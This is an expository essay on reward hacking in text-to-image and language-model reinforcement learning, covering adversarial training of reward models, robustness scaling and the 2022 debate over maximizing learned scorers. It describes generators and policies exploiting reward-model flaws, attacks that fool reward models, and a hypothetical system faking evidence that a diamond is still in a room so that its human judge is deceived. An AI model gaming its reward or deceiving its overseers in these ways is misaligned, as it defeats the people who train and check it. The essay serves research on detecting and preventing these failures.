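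These results are easier to reconcile if the form of the penalty matters. In the calculation above, a uniform penalty leaves the path unchanged because it treats every image alike. According to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026), *GARDO* adds a penalty for images whose reward is uncertain and also updates the reference model during training. When two images have the same reward, this selective penalty steers the generator toward the one whose reward is more certain, so it can change which images the generator learns to make, not only how fast it learns.

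Liu and colleagues also describe DDRL, which anchors the generator to real data instead of to the original model. It reverses the two distributions in the KL divergence and penalizes

E[log p_data(x) − log p_θ(x)]

averaged over real images. Its developers tested it in more than a million GPU-hours of experiments with 10,000 human evaluations. The reversed penalty is well suited to preserving variety, because it becomes large when the generator stops making some kind of real image. It is more lenient toward artifacts. If 10% of a generator's images were artifacts and the rest followed the real data exactly, the penalty would be only −log 0.9, or about 0.11, however bizarre the artifacts were. The usual KL penalty would grow without limit as those images became less likely under the original model.

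### Visible shortcuts

Some reward hacking gets past both defenses because the images are neither adversarial noise nor especially improbable under the prior. Liang and colleagues trained one generator on GenEval, which uses object detectors to check that a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers and colors. The generator drew the requested objects but simplified or left out the background. Robustness does not correct this error because it is on the manifold: a plain background is realistic, and the original model can also produce one.

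Adding HPS as a second reward brought back richer scenes. It also reduced and delayed reward hacking, but the shortcuts could still dominate during long training.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, studied such failures across several kinds of reward. They fine-tuned Janus-Pro, a model that interprets and generates images, for about 3,000 steps per reward. Training with HPS led to vivid, oversaturated pictures and began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Rewards from an object detector and from a language model that checks images against their prompts each led to simple scenes built around the requested objects. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier improvement but still produced saturated colors.

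With every reward, the generators produced malformed objects and bodies, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one picture, a human body merged with a bear's head. This training, like the evolutionary search of Nguyen and colleagues, used only the scorer's ratings and not its gradient, so a misleading gradient cannot fully explain reward hacking.

Hong and colleagues then tested whether reward models can detect such defects. They collected 202 pairs of images, each with one sound picture and one containing artifacts, and counted how often a reward model rated the sound one higher, with ties counting as half:

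| Reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| HPS | 53% |
| Aesthetic Score | 42% |
| ImageReward | 68% |
| Object detector | 58% |
| Language model that checks the prompt | 56% |
| ArtifactReward | 80% |

Guessing would give 50%. The detector and the prompt checker rated most pairs equally, since both still count a deformed chair as a chair.

These figures also weaken the case for RSA-FT. Its training reward, HPS, could hardly distinguish sound images from defective ones, and ImageReward, one of its evaluation metrics, was wrong or undecided in about a third of pairs. A method could therefore improve both ratings and still produce more deformed limbs. Flattening does not prevent this, because changing the pixels by a total of 0.01 is too little to repair a duplicated arm. If the reward model misses the defect, even the lowest rating among nearby images will be high.

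The last row of the table shows ArtifactReward, the group's own remedy. Its reward is the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. Hong and colleagues automatically refined the wording of the question on a small set of labeled images, so the model had an advantage on this kind of test.

ArtifactReward also helped in training. Fine-tuning the larger version of Janus-Pro on HPS alone lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475 on a benchmark judged by GPT-4o. With ArtifactReward added, realism rose to 0.661, although the aesthetic rating fell from 0.653 to 0.582. The gain in realism came from new information about what realistic images look like, which is the kind of information a generative prior would supply.

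### Adversarial training for text

The methods for images depend on continuous inputs, but text is discrete. A response is a sequence of words or word parts, so even the smallest edit changes at least one of these units, and a gradient with respect to the words is not readable text. Changing one word can reverse the meaning, so there is also no obvious radius within which the correct rating stays the same.

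Reinforcement learning avoids the first problem. The language model generates several responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The standard objective also includes a KL penalty. Because the update uses the reward model's scores and not its gradients, whether a robust reward model still helps is a separate question from whether its gradients look meaningful.

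Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained robust reward models for text, which is what Kim and Sim considered impractical for images. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a second language model to be the attacker. Let R₁ be the reward model under attack, R₂ another reward model, and T(x) the average rating that R₁ gives to ordinary responses to the prompt x. The attacker receives the reward

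R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x)

and a much lower reward otherwise. It therefore learns to write responses y that R₁ rates above average and R₂ rates as badly as possible. The weight λ is larger than 1, so that a response on which both models are merely enthusiastic to different degrees does not count as a success. When Bukharin and colleagues weighted the two models equally, the attack's success rate fell from 93% to 16%.

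The results go into the training data as follows:

1. Keep only the attacks that R₁ rates above average and on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly.
2. Pair each one with a well-rated ordinary response to the same prompt, and label the ordinary response as the better of the two.
3. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the human preference data, and train a new reward model from scratch.
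4. Attack the new reward model and repeat. After two rounds the attack no longer succeeded.

The new pairs don't need human labels because the method assumes that strong disagreement means a bad response. In a test that used a larger reward model in place of human judgment, this assumption held for the attacker's responses, where disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with quality, but not for ordinary responses, where the correlation was only −0.05. Disagreement is therefore useful for finding attacks, but it is a poor penalty to apply to every response.

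The attacks exposed large errors in leading reward models. One gave high ratings to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation. Human annotators judged the attacker's response the worse of the pair in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases for the three models. An older attack that replaces words with synonyms succeeded in only 13% to 20% of cases. The most useful adversarial examples for text were not small perturbations, because a small change in wording seldom makes a response much worse.

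Adv-RM therefore has more in common with dual adversarial training, the hybrid method of Yin and colleagues, than with ordinary adversarial training. Adv-RM and the hybrid method both search for outputs that the scorer overrates, without restricting the search to a fixed radius, and then train the scorer to prefer ordinary outputs. In Adv-RM the preferred responses come from the original language model, so the reward model also learns part of the prior, because it learns something about what typical responses look like.

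Bukharin and colleagues then trained language models on the new reward models. With real preference data, the language model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model, according to outside judges. In the experiment with a stand-in for human judgment, peak quality was only slightly higher, and the main benefit was that quality fell less afterward.

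The method took 672 GPU-hours, about three times the 224 that conventional training took. It misses any error that both reward models share. Adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar.

Bukharin and colleagues describe the KL-penalized objective as their standard setup, but they do not report the penalty's strength or a run without it. Their results suggest that a robust reward model can help when used with a KL penalty, but do not show whether it could replace the penalty.

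### Robust advantage signs

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues tested this directly in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) by varying the strength of the KL penalty. Like Kim and Sim, they left the reward model unchanged and altered how training used it.

SignCert-PO starts from the advantage, which is a response's rating minus the average rating of a group of responses to the same prompt. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the reward model gets the sign wrong, training reinforces a bad response or suppresses a good one.

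A typical reward model ends in a linear layer, which computes the rating as w·h + b from a list of features h. If h_j is the feature list of response j and h̄ the group's average, the advantage is A_j = w·(h_j − h̄). Changing the weights w by δ changes the advantage by δ·(h_j − h̄), so the smallest change that can flip its sign has the length

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

The sign of a response's advantage is fragile if the response's rating is close to the average or its features are unusual for the group. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j, where ε is the size of error in w that it guards against. If two responses both have an advantage of 1 and their features lie at distances of 2 and 10 from their groups' averages, their radii Δ_j are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the first advantage shrinks to 0.6 and the second becomes −1, so training makes the second response less likely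 instead of more.

For a positive advantage, the result equals A_j − ε‖h_j − h̄‖. Like the flattened reward in RSA-FT, this is a rating minus a radius times the length of a gradient, but the gradient is taken with respect to the reward model's last-layer weights instead of the pixels. Here the penalty does change the ranking of responses, even though the layer is linear, because each response has its own features.

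Ono and colleagues trained language models to summarize posts and to follow instructions. A separate judge model, which played no part in the updates, compared the results with reference responses. The table gives the share of comparisons that each model won:

| Task and model | Before reinforcement learning | Standard method | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
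| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

On the instruction task, standard training made both models worse, while SignCert-PO made them better. The gains were largest when the reward model was small or trained on little preference data. On summaries, SignCert-PO gave no gain with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and a competing method that changes how the reward model is trained reached 78.3%. Ono and colleagues used the judge's verdicts to choose every method's settings, so all the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

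The standard method in these runs already included a KL penalty. In summarization with Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO did better than the standard method at penalties of 0.005 and 0.01. When the group reduced the penalty to 0.001, quality collapsed with both methods. They conclude that SignCert-PO and the KL penalty are complementary, and that SignCert-PO widens the range of penalties at which training does not collapse.

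The training curves also indicate that SignCert-PO does more than slow the optimization down. With the standard method, the judge's rating peaked and then fell as the language model moved away from its starting point. Stopping at that peak would still have given a lower rating than SignCert-PO reached at the end of training with much less drift. The reward model also remained more accurate on the language model's current responses under SignCert-PO, at around 60% instead of falling toward the 50% expected from guessing.

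An accuracy of 60% is still poor, and SignCert-PO cannot recover preferences that the reward model never learned. It reduces the influence of ratings that a small change to the reward model's last layer could reverse, but errors that the model makes with a large margin keep almost all their influence.

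## The dispute over the most face-like image

Reward hacking in an image generator spoils some pictures, but it would be far more serious in an AI system that rated possible plans with a learned scorer and carried out the highest-rated one. People who worry about AI risk have long disagreed about how likely this failure is. In 2022 their disagreement turned to what the most face-like image would look like, a question to which robust classifiers are directly relevant.

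### Faces and noses

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, started the exchange with *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), in which she looked for gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would probably be disastrous. One premise of that argument is that human values are fragile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on AI risk, had argued in 2009 that leaving a single component out of a description of human values could ruin the result. If the description left out boredom, for example, the ideal future under it might be one perfect moment repeated forever.

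Grace replied that this example shows only what happens when a component drops to zero, whereas a system that learns from data is more likely to get every component slightly wrong. Human faces are also fragile in Yudkowsky's sense, since a face without a nose does not look human, yet image generators trained on photographs do not leave out noses. Grace showed eight faces from a face-generating website, without picking the best, and all looked normal. The worst failure Grace remembered from the site was a face made of neon green goo. Leaving out boredom when writing down human values from memory is like a child leaving out the nose when drawing a face from memory.

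The essay also expresses the point as a distance d between an AI system's values and a person's. Safety does not require d to be zero, because people's values also differ from one another. More training data should make d smaller, but Grace allowed that training might produce a system that only pretends to have the intended goals, in which case d could be arbitrarily large.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, answered on Twitter: "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He objected that the website shows typical faces, while a powerful optimizer would look for the image with the highest rating. He and Yudkowsky later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) describe as the nearest thing to a canonical case for AI doom.

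For ordinary classifiers, the evidence supports Soares. Nguyen and colleagues searched for the images that a classifier rated most highly, and most of what they found was unrecognizable. But a face generator does not work by maximizing a classifier's rating, and the argument then moved to whether that difference matters.

### Sampling and maximizing

Several commenters objected that Soares had misdescribed image generators, which draw samples from a learned distribution rather than search for the most face-like image. One tried the closest equivalent to such a search, using a GAN that turns a list of normally distributed random numbers into a face. The commenter set every number to zero, the point of highest probability density, and got an ordinary human face.

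Soares's defenders replied that the most probable output is not the highest-rated one. The most probable essay would be a single word, because each further word multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so it is of no use to someone who wants an excellent essay. That person needs a reliable way to tell which essay is best, which is much harder to learn than what essays usually look like.

A scorer can be correct 99.9999% of the time and still be useless for a large search. Suppose the true quality of outputs follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the scorer rates them correctly except for one in a million, which it overrates by 100 points. A single draw will almost never be faulty, but a batch of a million has a 63% chance of containing at least one faulty output. If it does, a faulty output will get the highest rating, because the best true quality in the batch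 will be about 4.9. With ten million draws, this outcome is nearly certain.

Rare errors can matter even when no one is searching for them. If a face generator fails once in a million pictures, its users lose one picture and its developers can retrain it. But when a system makes irreversible decisions, there may be no chance to correct an error. A low average error rate does not limit the damage from the worst error, so convincing faces are weak evidence that a similar system would be safe when the stakes are high.

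Grace's defenders also suggested that a planning system could work like a guided diffusion model, in which a generative model supplies realistic plans and a scorer steers toward good ones. The generative model would keep the plans away from inputs on which the scorer fails. One commenter noted that diffusion planners already show the same trade-off as image models, since stronger guidance produces plans with higher ratings but less realism.

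Grace gives a separate reason to doubt that AI systems will be strict maximizers. Exact maximization is computationally intractable, so every real system falls short of it. Buyers may not want systems that come close either, if maximizers tend to have harmful side effects. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

The rejoinder was that sampling from human-like plans gives human-like results. To do better, a system has to favor plans that people rarely or never produce, and the prior works against exactly those. With a KL penalty of strength β, a plan that is 10¹² times less likely than a typical plan under the prior needs a rating higher by β · log 10¹², or about 27.6β, just to become equally likely. That protects against a disastrous plan of this rarity, but it also suppresses an equally rare brilliant plan.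 Only the rating can distinguish the two, so a system that needs unusual plans depends on its scorer again. (In practice, reward hacking also occurs under a KL penalty.)

One defender of Soares proposed a test in which someone trains a diffusion model on every kind of picture except faces, then uses a classifier to guide it toward faces. The commenter expected the results to be nightmarish, or at least very hard to get right. With ordinary generators, the target is already common in the training data, which makes the prior look more helpful than it would be for a new goal.

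However, a plan can be exceptional even if each step is fairly ordinary. Suppose a system makes 20 decisions and each time takes the best of 100 typical options. Choosing at random among the same options would produce the same sequence only once in 10⁴⁰ attempts. Yet the system rates just 2,000 options, so the chance that the faulty scorer described above gets any of them wrong is about 0.2%. The reply is too strong if it means that better-than-human results always require an enormous search. But this method works only if the scorer can judge steps separately and good steps add up to a good plan, and many difficult tasks may not meet those conditions.

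### A scorer that is safe to maximize

Both sides assumed that a hard enough search would find errors in a learned scorer. Robust scorers raise a third possibility, that maximizing the score could be safe if the scorer were sound, meaning correct on every input the search can reach. Some tasks already have such a scorer. The rules of Go determine who has won, so however hard a program searches for a winning game, the final result will be scored correctly.

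Adversarially trained classifiers are a partial step in this direction. Long gradient ascent on a robust classifier tends to produce recognizable features, though not necessarily a realistic picture. The image that a robust scorer rates most face-like might therefore have eyes and a nose, which is more than one would expect from Soares's remark, but it could still look wrong.

Soundness also requires the scorer to measure the right quantity. In the example with two bell curves, the classifier was perfect, but its highest rating lay far from the data because it measured how clearly a point belonged to a class, not how typical the point was. Similarly, a perfect face classifier might rate a caricature above any photograph because the caricature could not be confused with anything else. A perfect measure of how good a future is would not have this problem, since the future it rated highest would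 be the best one, however unusual it was.

Another objection to Grace was that an AI system might understand human values well and still not pursue them. Other commenters answered that it matters how well machines can learn a usable measure of those values, because developers need one to train the system before it becomes too capable to correct. A sound scorer would provide that measure, but it would not guarantee that the trained system adopts it as its own goal, which is the exception Grace had allowed for.

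### Errors that testing does not find

In the 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Zack M. Davis, who claims no expertise in the field, considers whether a sound scorer is achievable. "Squiggles" is Yudkowsky's word for the places where a learned function departs from the intended one. Davis argues that a function that is right on nearly all natural inputs is still unsafe as the target of an enormous search for unnatural ones, so AI's long-term prospects may depend heavily on how robust machine learning can become.

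The essay describes two explanations for adversarial examples. The first is that training produces a solution that is almost right, and high-dimensional geometry makes the remaining errors hard to find. Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to separate points on two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, the network made no mistakes on 10 million test points, but the spheres still contained points that it misclassified.

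The network's decision boundary was an ellipsoid, which shows how this can happen. Suppose that it assigns a point x with n coordinates to the inner sphere whenever

α₁x₁² + α₂x₂² + … + αₙxₙ² < 1

The network classifies every point correctly if each α lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. At a random point on the inner sphere, each squared coordinate is close to 1/n, so the sum is close to the average of all the α's. If some are too large and others too small, the errors cancel. But where the sphere meets the first axis, x₁ is 1 and every other coordinate is 0, so the sum equals α₁. If α₁ is 1.2, the network misclassifies that point. Most of the network's α's were outside the correct range, but random testing almost never reaches the points where this causes errors, whereas an optimizer moves directly to them.

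The second explanation is that classifiers learn patterns that are invisible to people but predict the label. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained a model only on adversarial examples, each labeled with the class it had been designed to produce. For example, a picture of a bird that had been altered so that a classifier output "bicycle" was labeled "bicycle." The model did well on normal photographs, so the invisible patterns must have carried real information. This explanation also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another.

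The two explanations suggest different remedies. More data and more precise training should reduce the errors in the spheres example. They would not stop a model from using a pattern that predicts the label, because ordinary training rewards its use. To prevent that, developers have to change the training objective, as adversarial training does.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2018

Davis connects the question to a 2018 exchange between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had proposed building safe AI by having each system help train and check the next. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave squiggles in anything as complex as human-level thought, and he did not think any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. He thought inputs that looked normal by the standards of the training data would still break the system, and that a powerful intelligence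 could find those inputs. He also doubted that Ian Goodfellow, an early researcher on adversarial examples, would have a competitive method without such errors by the time someone tried to build human-level AI. He still favored giving Goodfellow a billion dollars if Goodfellow could use it.

Christiano's best guess was that a network must be larger, and therefore needs more data, to answer correctly on all perturbed images than on most natural images. He thought adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

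He also questioned how much precision safety requires. If a system produces strange inputs, developers can train it on those inputs and repeat the process as it changes. The remaining danger is a failure so severe that nobody can correct it. To prevent this, a system only has to avoid catastrophe by a wide margin, which does not require matching human judgment exactly. Another participant doubted that developers could treat catastrophe as a separate problem, because a large project consists of many decisions and the same flaw could affect all of them.

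Christiano thought there was more than a one in three chance that alignment methods would keep working as AI improves, without constant new effort. He believed Yudkowsky put the chance below one in ten. The gap is smaller than the tone of their exchange suggests, and Christiano did not consider it the main reason for their wider disagreement.

### Changes that move both people and models

Davis was cautiously optimistic because the neuroscientists Guy Gaziv, Michael J. Lee and James J. DiCarlo had found in experiments that attacks on robust classifiers can also change what people see (*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*).

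They used four versions of a ResNet-50 classifier, one trained normally and three trained adversarially at ℓ2 radii of 1, 3 and 10. They ran PGD with each version on photographs from nine categories, such as dogs, frogs and crabs. In one experiment, the attack could push the classifier to any wrong category, and in another it had to reach a chosen one. The main results are for changes of up to 30 in ℓ2 distance, less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet pictures. Random changes of that size did not affect people's answers.

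The team recruited 119 people online. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and the participant then chose one of the nine categories. The team corrected for careless answers by including simple shapes that anyone could identify. At a distance of 30, the untargeted attack on the classifier trained at radius 3 produced the result mentioned earlier, in which about 90% of answers no longer named the original category. When the attack had a target, people chose the target category about 60% of the time with the classifiers trained at radii 3 and 10, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target category, within the same distance, had no measurable effect.

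The effect hardly changed when the team showed the pictures for between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds, so short viewing times do not explain it. More robust training was not always better. The classifier trained at radius 1 agreed less with people, but the one trained at radius 10 needed slightly larger changes to influence people than the one trained at radius 3. This fits the finding by Srinivas and colleagues that gradients become less recognizable when training is excessively robust.

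The attack also worked on pictures from the internet and social media (55% success) and on uniform noise (70%). The noise result is surprising because Salvatore and colleagues found that robust classifiers mostly turned noise into more noise. Having only nine answers to choose from probably helped, since a faint suggestion of a bird is enough if the other answers fit even less. Gaziv and colleagues say that the pictures made from noise were often unconvincing for some categories.

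Gaziv and colleagues call these nearby changes "wormholes" because they connect categories that seem far apart. The changes are visible, though small compared with the distance between photographs. A distance of 30, spread evenly over the picture, would change each color value by about 20 on the scale from 0 to 255, but the attack concentrates the change where it has the most effect. People who reported a different animal may often have been right, because the picture now contained visible parts of one.

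The experiments suggest that robust classifiers rely on much the same features as people do, which is encouraging for training a sound scorer. Agreement is still incomplete, since people needed changes about twice as large as a separately trained robust network needed for the same effect. But small, carefully chosen alterations to an image can also change people's judgments. A scorer that copied human judgment perfectly would copy this weakness too, and an optimizer might be able to exploit it.

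### How robust accuracy scales

Christiano's prediction about capacity and data is partly testable. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under ℓ∞ attack at radius 8 rose from 45.8% in 2017 (Mądry and colleagues) to about 71% by 2023. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised it to 74%, while the best accuracy on clean images was close to 100%. A highly robust classifier that Salvatore and colleagues examined in 2026 was still in this range.

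Bartoldson and colleagues asked how much further scale could take these methods. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million artificial images and fitted the loss under attack with the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of images, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and data set grow, and E is the loss that remains however large they become. E is proportional to (1 + FID)^ε, where ε is another fitted constant, not a perturbation radius, so artificial images with a worse FID leave a higher final loss. These images came from generative models, mostly diffusion models, so the most robust scorers already depend on generative priors for their training data.

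According to the fit, accuracy under attack levels off near 90% even with unlimited perfect data. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images. They fell short of 100% because about a tenth of the images no longer looked like their original category. For example, people disagreed with the label "horse" for one attacked picture of a horse. Counting such answers as errors makes classifiers look further from human performance than they are.

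Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance on a data set of tiny pictures in ten classes would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat more than 10²¹ for their best classifier. They calculate that this would take 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. A million such chips would need 75 years.

These results partly support both men. As Christiano expected, larger networks and more data make adversarial training more effective, and the predicted limit is about the human level, with no sign of a barrier well below it. But Yudkowsky's claim was about realistic amounts of computing power, and the estimate supports it if methods stay the same. The estimate extrapolates over almost nine orders of magnitude, so the exact figure deserves little confidence. Better methods could also reduce the computation needed. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous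 record with 20% less training computation just by choosing the sizes of the network and data set more carefully.

The benchmark is also much easier than the problem Yudkowsky had in mind. It allows only a small change to each pixel value and uses a fixed set of known attacks, whereas he was concerned with errors that a powerful intelligence could find by any means. Even a perfect score on CIFAR-10 would not show that such errors were gone.

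Scaling up data and models without adversarial training improves a different kind of robustness. Zimmerli (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The tests included random perturbations, masks, corruptions such as blur, and changes of artistic style. On average, ten times as much data lowered the rate of successful attacks by 3.2%, and a model ten times as large lowered it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected data did better than others trained on far more data. None of these tests uses the model's gradient to find the worst possible change, so the gains are weak evidence of how robust a scorer would be as the target of an optimizer.

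### Plans have no perturbation radius

Adversarial training also needs a defined set of perturbations and the correct label for every perturbed input. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* pointed out that developers have neither when a scorer judges plans or futures.

The choice of perturbations matters even for images, since a classifier trained against ℓ2 attacks can remain weak against ℓ∞ attacks. For plans, it is unclear what counts as a small change. Altering one digit in a dose can make a treatment poisonous, while rewording the whole plan may change nothing important. The commenter argued that if the attacker is a superintelligent system trying to reshape the world, the set of perturbations might have to include anything the system could do.

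Labels raise a separate problem. For images, developers assume that every picture within the radius keeps its original label. That assumption already fails for about a tenth of the attacked CIFAR-10 images in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues. Developers have no reason to assume that neighboring plans are equally good, so people would have to judge new cases, which is slow and expensive. People may also make mistakes that an optimizer can exploit.

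Plans are also harder to judge than pictures. A person can tell whether an image looks like a face by looking at it, but a plan's quality depends on consequences that may be hidden or far in the future. A capable system could also make things look better than they are. If the task is to keep a diamond in a room, a convincing picture of the diamond may satisfy a human judge after the diamond is gone. More training on the judge's answers would then teach the scorer to approve of the deception.

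Both requirements have partial workarounds. Christiano's proposal to train on whatever inputs the system produces needs no radius, and a scorer that only has to reject catastrophes needs less detailed labels than one that ranks every plan. Bukharin and colleagues' method for text also works without a radius or new human labels, but people could check its results because they could read the responses and tell which was worse.

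The commenter doubted that adversarial training could be extended far enough and thought that people would first need to better understand how to reason about values, including how to recognize errors in their own judgments. Christiano's wide margin lowers the standard, but the labels must still be reliable. If a scorer wrongly approves even one catastrophic plan, and that plan also appears to offer the best results, a thorough search will select it.
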